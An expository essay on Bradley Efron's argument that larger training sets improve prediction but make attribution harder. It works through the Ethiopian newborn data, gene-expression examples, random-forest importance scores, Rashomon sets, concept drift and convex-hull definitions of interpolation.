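# Why larger training sets improve prediction and make its causes harder to identify

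## Efron's claim and the terms it uses

Statisticians use records of past cases for prediction, which means guessing the outcome of a new case, and for attribution, which means saying what an outcome or a prediction depends on. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron argued that larger training sets help with prediction, making the task "more interpolative and less extrapolative", but make attribution harder. He made this brief remark under the fifth of six criteria for comparing traditional regression, which fits an equation to data, with newer methods that he called pure prediction algorithms.

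A *training set* is a collection of cases with known outcomes. Each case has *input variables*, the measurements that a prediction may use. A computer procedure uses the training set to produce a *model*, a rule that predicts the outcome of a new case from its input variables. The model's *error rate* is the share of its predictions that are wrong. This rate is usually lower on the training cases than on new ones, because the procedure fitted the model to the training cases. Researchers therefore set aside a *test set* of other cases and measure the error rate on those.

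A pure prediction algorithm, such as a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined), is designed only to achieve a low error rate. Traditional regression starts with an assumption about how the data arose, but a pure prediction algorithm does not require one. Interpolation is prediction for cases that resemble the training cases, and extrapolation is prediction for cases that differ from them in a way that matters to the outcome.

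### Three tasks on one data set

Efron separates regression into prediction, estimation and attribution, and he shows all three on the records of 812 very sick babies, of whom 605 lived and 207 died. The records come from a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, where Mediratta, Amare and colleagues (2020), in *Derivation and validation of a prognostic score for neonatal mortality in Ethiopia*, set out to build a warning score that nurses could use without laboratory tests. Efron was one of the co-authors. For his own example he took 11 input variables, the remainder of an initial list of 81 after preliminary tests and talks with the doctors. He put them all on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

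log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

Here π is a baby's probability of death, the x's are the 11 measurements, and the β's are coefficients fitted to the data.

**Prediction** concerns the individual baby. The fitted equation gives each baby a probability of death, and Efron predicted death whenever it exceeded 0.25, a low threshold chosen because most babies lived. This rule was wrong for 18% of the babies. Predicting survival every time would have been wrong for 25.5%, so the improvement was modest. The 18% was measured on the same babies used to fit the equation. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to most of the cases and tests it on the rest, gave an error rate of 20%, and the rate on 246 babies from the following year was 22%. A random forest had an error rate of 17%, so the newer kind of method improved little on the equation for this small problem.

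**Estimation** concerns the equation. In the traditional view, the data are noisy observations of a true surface, which here is the probability of death at every combination of the 11 measurements. The coefficients describe that surface, and their standard errors measure the uncertainty in the description. For a baby with average values on everything, Efron's coefficients imply a 17.5% probability of death. If respiratory distress is one standard deviation worse than average, the probability rises to about 32%. The coefficient for respiratory distress is 0.78, with a standard error of 0.14. Changing it by two standard errors in either direction, with the other coefficients held fixed, moves the 32% down to 26% or up to 38%.

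**Attribution** means judging, for each variable, whether its coefficient could plausibly be zero. The usual tool is the p-value, the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true coefficient were zero. Six of the 11 variables were significant at the customary 5% level: gestational age, birthweight, the Apgar score (a quick rating of a newborn's condition), respiratory distress, mental status, and CPAP. Heart rate was far from significant, with a coefficient of 0.013 and a standard error of 0.108.

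A method can do one of these jobs well and another poorly, as an example from Efron shows. Suppose we take 25 measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and estimate the mean by either their average or their median. The average has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The median's is 1.57 times as large, about 0.063, which makes it a poor estimator. If we instead use the average or the median to predict a 26th measurement, the expected squared errors become 1.04 and 1.063, because the new measurement has its own variance of 1, which no method can remove. The median is now only 2% worse. An inefficient estimator can therefore predict almost as well as an efficient one.

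The original newborn study shows a further difficulty with attribution more clearly than Efron's summary does. The score that Mediratta and colleagues published has four variables rather than six, and it does not include CPAP. Efron describes CPAP as a sign of airway blockage, but it stands for continuous positive airway pressure, a form of breathing support, so the variable records a treatment. Of the babies who died, 59% were on it at admission, against 10% of the survivors. It is an excellent predictor, presumably because doctors gave it to babies who were already struggling to breathe. The team left it out because they wanted a score that reflected the babies' condition before treatment.

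They left out the Apgar score because more than 15% of its values were missing. When they put it back, using only babies with complete records, the model did about as well as before. It ranked a baby who died as higher-risk than a survivor in 88% of all possible pairs with the four variables, and in 90% with the Apgar score added. One hospital's records therefore supported two defensible lists of "the variables that matter", and the choice between them depended on what the analysts wanted the list for. Efron acknowledges that significance in his sense does not prove cause.

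Efron expects attribution to hold beyond the data it came from. When he refitted the regression to the second year's babies, the 11 new coefficients had a correlation of 0.79 with the old ones. Respiratory distress remained very important, with its coefficient rising from 0.78 to 1.13, but the coefficient for mental status fell from 1.10 to 0.41. The two groups of babies also differed, as half of the second group died. He judged that the analysis had found something of more than passing interest, though hardly a law of nature.

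### The quarrel behind the claim

The argument goes back to *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), a polemic by a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables into outcomes, and he divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume some mechanism inside the box, such as a linear equation, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. He estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought most of them were on the wrong track, because conclusions drawn from a fitted equation describe the equation's mechanism and may be false if the equation imitates nature badly.

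Efron, one of the invited commentators, was sceptical. The paper looked to him like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office will be happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the ultimate purpose of most statistical surveys is to identify causes. Breiman agreed that this is often their purpose, but added that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust the variables it identifies as important. If he was right, anything that improves prediction, including a larger training set, should also help attribution.

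Over the next two decades the algorithms got most of the attention. Efron and Hastie (2016), in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a textbook, said this was because prediction is commercially valuable, and called prediction "the simplest use of regression theory". By 2020 Efron conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about where the field was going. But he still doubted that methods built for prediction could also perform attribution, and his remark about training sets is part of that doubt.

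Efron's 2020 paper drew replies. Yu and Barter (2020), in *The Data Science Process*, disputed the general opposition between prediction and attribution. They reported that the two "can go hand-in-hand", citing their group's success in using random forests to find gene interactions in fruit fly embryos, but did not discuss what happens to either as a training set grows. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, saw "more of a continuum" between old and new methods. In his *Rejoinder*, Efron (2020) granted that the two cultures had more in common than he had allowed, but maintained that five of his six criteria still held, more or less, including the one about the size of data sets. The exception, in his view, was the contrast between long-term scientific truth and short-term accuracy.

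### Three statements in one

The claim combines three statements, and it needs all of them:

1. Larger training sets make prediction more interpolative.
2. Interpolation is easier than extrapolation.
3. Larger training sets make attribution harder.

Efron supports the claim that interpolation is easier than extrapolation with experiments. In one of them, a gene study of prostate cancer, a model did far worse on the men with the highest ID numbers than on men picked at random. He has no similar evidence for the claim about size, because none of his examples compares results before and after enlarging the training set. He chose small data sets because they can be better for exposing the limits of a method.

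Efron argues for the harm to attribution but does not test it. Attribution works best, he says, when all the cases come from a narrowly defined population, such as patients with one disease in a clinical trial. Pure prediction algorithms do not require this, so their users can include data from mixed populations. In a footnote, he repeats the professional folklore that experienced statisticians stop reading an article if it opens by announcing that over a million people answered a question, because they know a random sample of 1,000 would have been far better.

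Both points seem sound, but they are about how people assemble large data sets, and they do not show that having more cases causes the problem by itself. If the hospital had supplied four times as many babies from the same population, the standard errors would have roughly halved, and it would have been easier to tell a small coefficient from zero. Efron's claim is stronger if "larger" means more variables per case, since a longer list of candidates usually makes it harder to find the ones that matter. Whether the third statement is true may depend on whether the data set gains cases or variables.

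### Columns and rows

"Attribution" is ambiguous as well. A training set is at bottom a table. Here are three lines of one, with invented values:

| | Gestational age (weeks) | Birthweight (grams) | Respiratory distress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby 1 | 39 | 3,100 | none | lived |
| Baby 2 | 30 | 1,350 | severe | died |
| Baby 3 | 34 | 2,050 | moderate | lived |

*Variable attribution* means working out which columns of the data matter to the outcome, such as whether birthweight matters to survival once we know the gestational age. If the model predicts that a new baby will die, *data attribution* is working out how much a row of the training set, such as Baby 2, influenced that prediction, and whether the prediction would have been different without her.

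Efron describes a table with n rows and p columns and places attribution on "the p side", meaning the columns. He treats the rows as cases that need a prediction and does not ask which past cases a given prediction came from.

The two questions can have different answers. A variable can matter a great deal even if no single baby's record does, because hundreds of records show the same pattern and any one of them could be left out. But changing the rows can change which variables a model uses. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the rows from a training set and growing a new decision tree could produce a tree quite different from the original, with almost the same error rate on the test set. This fits poorly with his reply to Efron, because equally accurate models deserve equal trust, and these two disagreed about which variables to use.

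Public disputes about current AI models are mostly about rows, the training examples. People argue about whether a novelist's books influenced a paragraph that resembles her style, or which documents led a model to repeat a falsehood. A language model's input is text rather than a set of named columns such as "birthweight", though one can still ask which words of a prompt affected the answer. Efron's reasons for pessimism concern variables that are numerous, weak and drawn from mixed populations. Similar reasons may apply to training examples, but he did not argue that they do, and that claim needs its own evidence.

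## Why accurate prediction does not reveal which variables matter

A method can predict well even if it estimates poorly. In Efron's example of 25 measurements, the median's squared error was 1.57 times the average's for estimating the true mean, but only 1.02 times for predicting a 26th measurement, because most of the prediction error came from random variation in the 26th measurement.

The median's weakness comes back if we predict the average of several new measurements, because their individual deviations then partly cancel. For m new measurements, the ratio of the two squared errors is

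(1/m + 1.57/25) / (1/m + 1/25)

This is 1.16 for 10 new measurements, 1.46 for 100, and 1.57 in the limit. Efron remarks that we can think of estimation as predicting future averages. So a rough description of the risks may be good enough for predicting what happens to one baby, but not for forecasting the death rate of a whole ward.

Xie and Zheng (2020), in *Discussion of Professor Bradley Efron's Article on "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution"*, found the same thing in a small neural network. They generated 300 training cases from a network whose weights they knew, then fitted a network of the same form in two ways, with their own optimiser and with a standard software package. For one weight with a true value of 1, the mean squared error of the estimate was 0.07 with the optimiser and 4.87 with the package. Yet on new cases like the training ones, the package's prediction intervals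 were only about 3% longer than the optimiser's and contained the outcome almost equally often.

Some of the difference in the weights doesn't matter, because in a network of this kind, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. But the two fitted networks also differed in substance, since the package's intervals were twice as long on new cases from a different distribution. Anyone who read the package's weights as a description of how the outcome arises would have been badly wrong, and tests on ordinary cases would have shown almost no sign of the error.

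### Real genes among a million others

None of this involves choosing among variables, so it bears on attribution only indirectly. To examine attribution directly, Efron uses an idealised gene study. Researchers measure the activity of many genes in n people, half of them healthy and half sick. Most of the genes (N₀) are null, meaning their average activity is the same in both groups. The other N₁ are real, meaning they are slightly more active in the sick. All measurements are independent and have a variance of 1. A real gene averages +Δ/√n in sick people and −Δ/√n in healthy ones, where Δ (delta) is the effect size. With 100 people and an effect size of 1, the averages are +0.1 and −0.1, and someone who guessed a person's health from a single real gene would be right 54% of the time.

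The training data give each gene a score:

z = (√n / 2) × (average in the sick − average in the healthy)

On this scale, the scores of null genes are normally distributed with mean 0 and density f₀(z), and those of real genes are normally distributed with mean Δ and density f₁(z). Both distributions have a variance of 1.

For attribution, we want the probability that a gene with a given score is real. Bayes' rule gives

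P(real | z) = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N₁) × f₀(z)/f₁(z))

where f₁(z)/f₀(z) = e^(Δz − Δ²/2). If the null genes multiply faster than the real ones, N₀/N₁ grows without limit and the probability falls towards zero, whatever the score. Efron therefore concludes that attribution needs N₁ to be of order N₀. In other words, the real genes must remain a more or less fixed share of the whole.

For prediction, a new person arrives with a measurement Xⱼ on each gene, and we must guess whether this person is sick. We add the measurements up with weights, S = Σ wⱼXⱼ, and predict sickness if S is positive. The best weights are very nearly proportional to P(real | zⱼ), so a gene counts for more if its score makes it likelier to be real. The chance of a wrong prediction is about Φ(−R), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and R is the average of S in a sick person divided by its standard deviation. With the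 best weights,

R² ≈ (Δ²/n) × Σ P(real | zⱼ)²

When real genes are rare, P(real | z) is close to (N₁/N₀) × f₁(z)/f₀(z). Nearly all the scores then come from f₀, so we can replace the sum by N₀ times an average over f₀:

R² ≈ (Δ²/n) × (N₁²/N₀) × ∫ f₁(z)²/f₀(z) dz

Multiplying out, f₁²/f₀ = (1/√(2π)) × e^(−z²/2 + 2Δz − Δ²), which is e^(Δ²) times a normal density around 2Δ. The integral is therefore e^(Δ²), and

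R² ≈ N₁² Δ² e^(Δ²) / (n N₀)

(Efron's appendix has −Δ²/2 as the last term of the exponent, apparently a slip. That term would make the error rate in the example below 1.7% instead of 5%, but it does not affect the argument.) R stays constant if N₁ grows in proportion to √N₀, so prediction needs far fewer real genes than attribution. If N₁ grows more slowly than √N₀, R shrinks to zero and the predictions become no better than chance.

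Now take 100 people, an effect size of 1, and N₁ = 10√N₀. R² is then about 2.72 regardless of N₀.

| | 1 million null genes | 100 million null genes |
|---|---|---|
| Real genes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Prediction error | about 5% | about 5% |
| Chance that a gene with z = 3 is real | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Score at which a gene is as likely real as null | 5.1 | 7.4 |

The predictions remain as good as before, but a gene that looked promising is now very unlikely to be real. Looking only at higher scores does not help identify the real genes either. With a million null genes, we should expect an average of only 0.2 real genes out of 10,000 to score above 5.1. With 100 million, practically no real gene will reach 7.4.

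Prediction still works because it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. A gene with a score of 3 gets 18 times the weight of a gene with a score of 0 when there are a million null genes, and 20 times the weight when there are 100 million. Dividing all the weights by nine would not change any prediction, because S would keep its sign. But identifying the real genes depends on the probabilities themselves, which have become much smaller. Knowing which genes are real would still improve prediction, since with a list of the 10,000 real genes we could predict with almost no errors.

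One convenient assumption of the model is that every real gene is more active in the sick. If half of them were less active instead, the error rate in the example would rise to about 14%, though it would still not depend on N₀. A more serious assumption is that each gene's noise is independent. This independence is why the noise cancels in the sum, but genes in real tissue rise and fall together. So the √N₀ result is not a general law of genetics, but it does prove that prediction can be accurate even when identifying the genes that matter is hopeless.

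The example also adds genes without adding people, so it supports Efron's pessimism only for tables that gain columns (genes), not for those that gain rows (people). Because Δ is measured in standard errors, adding people would increase Δ and make the real genes easier to identify. Efron describes a study of blood vessels in the eye that covered about a million genetic variants but also more than 15,000 people. The researchers tested each variant separately, at a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by a million, and found 179 variants that passed, in five places on the genome.

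### Removing the important genes

Efron's prostate cancer data record the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 patients and 50 healthy controls. Efron randomly divided the men into a training set and a test set of 51 each and grew a random forest. Each tree in a forest is grown on a random resample of the training cases, and each split in a tree may use only a random selection of the variables, here about 78 of the genes. The trees' votes determine how each man is classified. The forest misclassified one of the 51 test men. When Efron repeated the procedure with 100 other random divisions of the men, two errors was the most common result.

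The software also gives every gene an *importance score*. The software measures how mixed a group of n men is by np(1 − p), where p is the share with cancer. Each split reduces the total of this measure across the groups, and a gene's importance is the sum of the reductions from the splits that use it. Suppose a split divides ten men, five of whom have cancer, into two groups of five, one with four cancer patients and the other with one. The total falls from 2.5 to 1.6, which adds 0.9 to the importance of the gene used for the split.

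In the prostate forest, 348 genes had positive scores, meaning that at least one tree used each of them. Gene 1031 scored highest, and about 25 others stood out. To see whether these were the genes that mattered, Efron deleted the top ones from the data and grew the forest again.

| Top genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 51 test men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

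A new forest, trained after every gene in the original forest had been removed, used 364 other genes and made no errors. After those were removed too, 712 genes in total, the next forest made one error.

In Efron's explanation, a great many genes correlate weakly with prostate cancer, and different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. Such genes are *weak predictors*, variables that barely help alone but help when combined with many others. Boosting, another pure prediction algorithm, relies on the same principle. Efron used it to add up hundreds of one-split trees, each of which would be little better than a coin toss alone, and the sum made two errors.

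With only 51 test men, one error changes the accuracy by about two percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small loss from deleting gene 1031. It gives much stronger evidence that a forest's accuracy is not a good reason to trust its list of genes. Three forests with no genes in common were almost equally accurate, and at most one of their lists can be the list of genes that matter.

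The experiment does not show why so many genes predict the disease. Each gene may add a little information of its own, as in the idealised model, or they may all reflect a few underlying differences, such as the mix of cells in a tissue sample. Studies of cancer "signatures", sets of genes whose activity predicts how a patient will fare, point towards the second explanation. Researchers often take a signature as a clue to the biology of the disease. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared each of 47 signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Eleven of the signatures had a weaker association with survival than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger association than 95% of the random sets.

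Later researchers made the comparison stricter by excluding from the random sets any gene involved in the same biological processes as the signature. They still found substitutes for all 48 breast cancer signatures they examined, and *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* reports the same result for 32 prostate signatures. These results are less striking than they sound because, as *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer are lacking a sensible biological meaning* explains, a random set counted as a substitute if its association with survival was statistically significant. That is an easier standard to meet than matching the signature's accuracy. *Severe testing with high-dimensional omics data for enhancing biomedical scientific discovery* estimates that a breast cancer signature has about 10¹⁴³ substitutes, but the number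 is so large partly because there are so many possible sets. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 genes from 10,000. The comparison with 1,000 random sets is better evidence because it shows how a typical random set performs.

### Methods that do name genes

Efron also tried methods that look for a few strong variables. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. It minimises

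(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome for person i, xᵢ that person's measurements, and the β's the coefficients. If λ (lambda) is large, nearly all the coefficients are exactly zero, and lowering it admits a few variables at a time. With the same training and test men as before, the lasso made 13 errors where the random forest had made one.

The *local false discovery rate* makes no predictions at all. It is the probability that a gene with a given score is null, and Efron estimated it by comparing the actual scores with those that null genes would produce:

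fdr(z) = φ(z) / f(z)

Here φ is the standard normal density and f is a smooth curve fitted to the 6,033 observed scores. The rate was close to 1 for scores between −2 and 2 and fell to 0.129 at a score of 4. Twenty-nine genes met the conventional threshold of 0.20, and if the estimates are right, fewer than six of them should be false alarms. When Efron refitted the lasso to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest also had large scores.

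So the worst predictor of the group gave a usable list of genes, and the best one did not. The lasso's agreement with the scores supports the list only mildly, since both come from the same 102 men and there is no known correct list to check them against. The false discovery rate at least indicates how often it is wrong, which the forest's importance scores do not. But it gives no reason to think that the other 6,004 genes are irrelevant.

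Part of the trouble is that "matters" has more than one meaning. Efron's scores look at each gene alone and measure whether its activity differs between patients and controls. Janson (2019), in *Model-X Knockoffs*, uses a stricter definition, in which a variable is unimportant if the outcome does not depend on it once we know all the others:

Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ

Here Y is the outcome, X₋ⱼ is all the variables except Xⱼ, and ⊥ means "is independent of". If two genes always have the same activity, neither is important by this definition, because the other already supplies its information. Yet deleting both might make the predictions much worse. When many genes have nearly the same activity, hundreds could matter in Efron's sense and hardly any in Janson's. The choice of definition depends on what the analyst wants to know, so more accurate predictions would not settle it.

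### The case for importance scores

Yu and Barter thought that Efron had dismissed importance scores too quickly. Their group's *iterative random forest* grows a series of forests, each favouring the genes that scored well in the one before. It then searches for combinations of genes that keep appearing together along tree branches. In their fruit fly work, the method confirmed known gene interactions and identified new ones.

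This is a success for attribution with a pure prediction algorithm. It is compatible with Efron's failure because the evidence for the interactions went beyond the accuracy of the predictions. The fruit fly researchers could check their results against known biology, and a method that recovers known interactions deserves some trust when it proposes others. They also required a combination to recur, whereas Efron accepted the scores from one forest.

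Yu and Barter also argue more generally that a model that predicts badly has probably not captured any underlying truth. That seems right, and it is a good reason to test traditional regressions on new data, which statisticians often neglect to do. But even if attribution requires accurate prediction, accuracy is not enough, because the prostate forests predicted accurately all three times and produced three different lists of variables. The accuracy requirement cannot be very strict either, since the lasso's list looked reasonable despite its 13 errors.

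The lasso also illustrates the continuum between old and new methods that Friedman and colleagues, including Tibshirani, described. It is an ordinary regression equation whose variables are chosen by an algorithm, and it can handle more variables than observations. In his rejoinder, Efron noted that the people most satisfied with how well the new methods fit with the old were those who had developed them, and he counted himself among the outsiders. In 2021 the statisticians Hooker and Mentch took a position between these two. They thought the divide had largely faded as statisticians came to understand random forests, but that this understanding had also exposed the limits of putting prediction first.

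### Equally accurate models that use different variables

Breiman called the underlying problem the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement within such a set. The models may make different predictions for the same case, or make the same predictions on different grounds, and an overall error rate doesn't show either kind of disagreement.

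Faster computers and better algorithms now let researchers list and compare thousands of these models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) collected at least 10,000 near-optimal small decision trees for each of many data sets. It ranked the variables by how much worse the trees performed when each one was missing, then compared this ranking with those from the single best tree and from the best 100. The figures below are Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

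| Data set | Best tree against 10,000 trees | Best 100 trees against 10,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Car | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The best tree's ranking of the variables is a fair guide to the other trees' rankings in some data sets. In the bank data, however, it was slightly worse than a random ranking, and the analyst could not have detected this from the tree's accuracy. But 100 trees were enough to recover much of the ranking, so using more trees can partly correct the instability of a single model's list.

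Correlated variables are one source of the disagreement. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an artificial example with 1,000 cases and 1,000 strongly correlated variables. The researchers saved the 1,000 best models that used only a few variables each. Variable 599 was among the most frequently chosen, in place of variable 600, and the two had similar importance scores. An analyst with only one of these models might have reported either variable as a discovery, even though the data gave little basis for choosing between them.

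The same thing happens with real cancer data, on a larger scale than Efron's. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) summarises work by Bontonou and colleagues (2025), who found that different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top genes. Genes further down the rankings also gave comparable results, much as they did for Efron's forests. The same paper summarises a study by Crawford and colleagues (2024), who found that technical settings of the fitting procedure changed which genes were selected without a matching change in accuracy. Neural networks add another source of variation because their training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. According to the research reviewed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), networks can learn different internal features under different training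 conditions, which leads to different explanations.

Even for a single fixed model, the ranking of variables depends on the scoring method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for one prediction among its input variables. Each method requires a rule for treating a variable as absent. For example, one might replace a baby's birthweight with the average, or with a value typical of otherwise similar babies. If the variables are correlated, these choices generally lead to different scores. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

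The usual remedy for disagreement among models is to report the range of a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, or to trust only the rankings on which all its members agree. Both approaches guard against the quirks of a single model, but neither accounts for variables missing from the data, a problem that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses together with the Rashomon effect. They also don't prevent readers from mistaking a consequence for a cause. When Efron grew a single decision tree for the newborns in Gondar, its first split was on CPAP, the breathing support that doctors gave to the sickest babies. Every accurate model of those records might rank CPAP near the top, and a hospital that treated the ranking as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that it should stop using CPAP.

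## What counts as interpolation and what counts as extrapolation

In the prostate study, the random forest misclassified one of 51 test men (2%) after a *random split*, in which chance assigns each case to the training set or the test set. Efron then divided the same 102 men by ID number, training the forest on the 51 lowest numbers and testing it on the 51 highest. Each half again had 25 healthy men and 26 patients. This time the forest misclassified 12 men (24%). Boosting made 14 errors, up from two on the random test set.

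Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Efron reports no more than seven errors for any of his 100 random splits. The forest didn't have fewer men to learn from, either. Efron suspects that the researchers recruited the men in order of ID number and that their methods changed slightly along the way. The evidence is mixed. Among the healthy men, the second-strongest pattern of variation in gene activity rose with ID number, but among the patients it did not. Whatever the cause, Efron would worry about recommending the forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

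### Predictors that last 30 days

Efron invented a study to show how such a gap can arise. One person arrives each day for 400 days, alternately from a treatment group and a control group, and a random forest predicts each person's group from the activity of 200 genes. A gene's activity is usually noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, each gene has one 30-day episode in which it becomes informative. During an episode, the gene averages +2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the group with the higher values is chosen at random. About 15 genes are therefore informative on a typical day. Someone who knew which genes these were, and which group had the higher values for each, would almost always predict the group correctly.

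The forest had an error rate of 19% when it was trained on 320 days picked at random and tested on the other 80. When it was trained on days 1 to 320 and tested on days 321 to 400, its error rate was about 45%, little better than tossing a coin.

Suppose gene 50 is informative from day 100 to day 129, with higher values in the treatment group. A random split puts about 24 of those days in the training set and six in the test set. From the 24 days the forest learns that high activity in gene 50 points to treatment, which is also true on the other six. In the early/late split the forest learns the same rule, but the test set starts on day 321, and gene 50 has been noise since day 130. Only episodes still running on day 320 can help with the test days, and they all end by day 349. If the forest does no better than chance on the remaining 51 test days, it makes about 25 of its 36 errors there.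 That leaves about 11 errors in the first 29 test days, an error rate of more than a third.

Efron calls such variables *ephemeral*. He suggests that pure prediction algorithms may depend on them more than traditional regression does, because the algorithms combine so many weak predictors. He presents this only as a conjecture, and neither example tests it, since he did not try a traditional regression on the same early/late splits. The regression for the newborns in Gondar got only slightly worse in its second year, but it used 11 carefully chosen variables and was applied to a different problem.

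### What a random test set measures

Let F be the distribution that the collected cases come from, with inputs X and outcome Y, and let L be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The error rate on a random test set estimates

Err(F) = E_F[L(Y, f(X))]

where f is the model and E_F means the average over cases from F. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. If future cases also come from F, it is an honest forecast of how the model will perform. If they come from another distribution, G, we need Err(G) instead. Enlarging the test set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of Err(F) more precise.

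A distribution has two parts, and either can change:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first part, p(x), is how common each kind of case is. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 80% of a hospital's patients are younger, the model's overall error rate is 14%. If the hospital later admits equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 20%. An analyst who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate from the original test set by giving the older patients more weight.

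The second part, p(y | x), is how the outcome depends on the inputs. If this changes, the 10% and 30% figures are themselves out of date, and reweighting can't correct them.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the process that generates the data. Efron's real-world example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's web searches. It did better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a few years, then failed badly. A random split of the data from the good years would have given no warning of this, because the test weeks would have been mixed among the training weeks. Efron writes that choosing a test set at random "is guaranteed to hide any drift effects".

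Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the problem to an assumption that usually goes unstated. Breiman wrote that his approach assumes only that the data are independent draws from some unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski suspect he took for granted that the cases he wanted to predict came from the same distribution, and they point out that many people have since applied out-of-sample tests where this isn't true. They want analysts to state which population they mean to predict and to allow for the possibility that it differs from the one that supplied the data.

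### Inside the convex hull

Saying that new cases "resemble" the old ones is vague, and researchers have made the idea precise in at least four ways. We can compare them by asking whether a post office program that learned to read handwritten digits from thousands of scanned examples is interpolating when it reads a new 7 on an envelope.

In the geometric definition, interpolation means that the new case lies inside the *convex hull* of the training cases. The hull is the set of all their weighted averages,

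x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. With one input variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A digit scanned at 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 variables a new case almost never lies inside the hull. An easier condition shows why. To be in the hull, a point must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values on every coordinate. On one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of old and new values together, and only the two end places are outside the range. So it falls inside with probability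 (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the d coordinates are independent, the probability of falling inside on all of them is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

For 1,000 training points this is 98% with 10 coordinates but only 14% with 1,000.

A new point is even less likely to fall inside the hull than inside this box, because the hull leaves out the box's corners, which hold nearly all of its volume in high dimensions. With 1,000 training points and 1,000 coordinates, the probability is exactly zero for continuous data. The training points all lie in a flat slice with at most 999 dimensions, just as any two points in a plane lie on a line, and a new point will miss that slice. For points spread evenly through a ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the probability goes to zero as the number of dimensions d grows, unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion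 at 100 dimensions.

They also measured hull membership for real images, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 50,000 training images. They turned each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear formula or a neural network trained on photographs, and kept only 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers. The second column below is a lower bound that holds even if the coordinates are not independent, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones.

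| Numbers kept | Within the training range on all of them | Inside the hull (random formula) | Inside the hull (trained network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 99.96% | 83% | 95% |
| 20 | at least 99.92% | 12% | 52% |
| 30 | at least 99.88% | 0% | 14% |

By this definition, reading the new 7 is almost certainly extrapolation, and so is reading nearly every other digit, although networks read them very well. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that extrapolation need not be avoided and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will do. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a 2020 paper on training models to cope with changed conditions, uses the same definition and accepts that predicting well therefore requires extrapolation, even when training and test cases come from one distribution.

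The definition also fails to separate the cases Efron wanted to separate. Each of his 51 training men is a point with 6,033 coordinates, one for each gene, so their convex hull has at most 50 dimensions. The men in both the random and the late test sets almost certainly lay outside it, yet the forest misclassified 2% of the random set and 24% of the late set.

A case can also lie inside the hull and still be unlike anything in the data. Suppose doctors have given patients either drug A or drug B, at doses from 0 to 10 units, but never both. The hull of these cases is a triangle that includes 3 units of A combined with 3 of B. Predicting the effect of that combination counts as interpolation, even though no patient has taken the two drugs together and they might interact dangerously.

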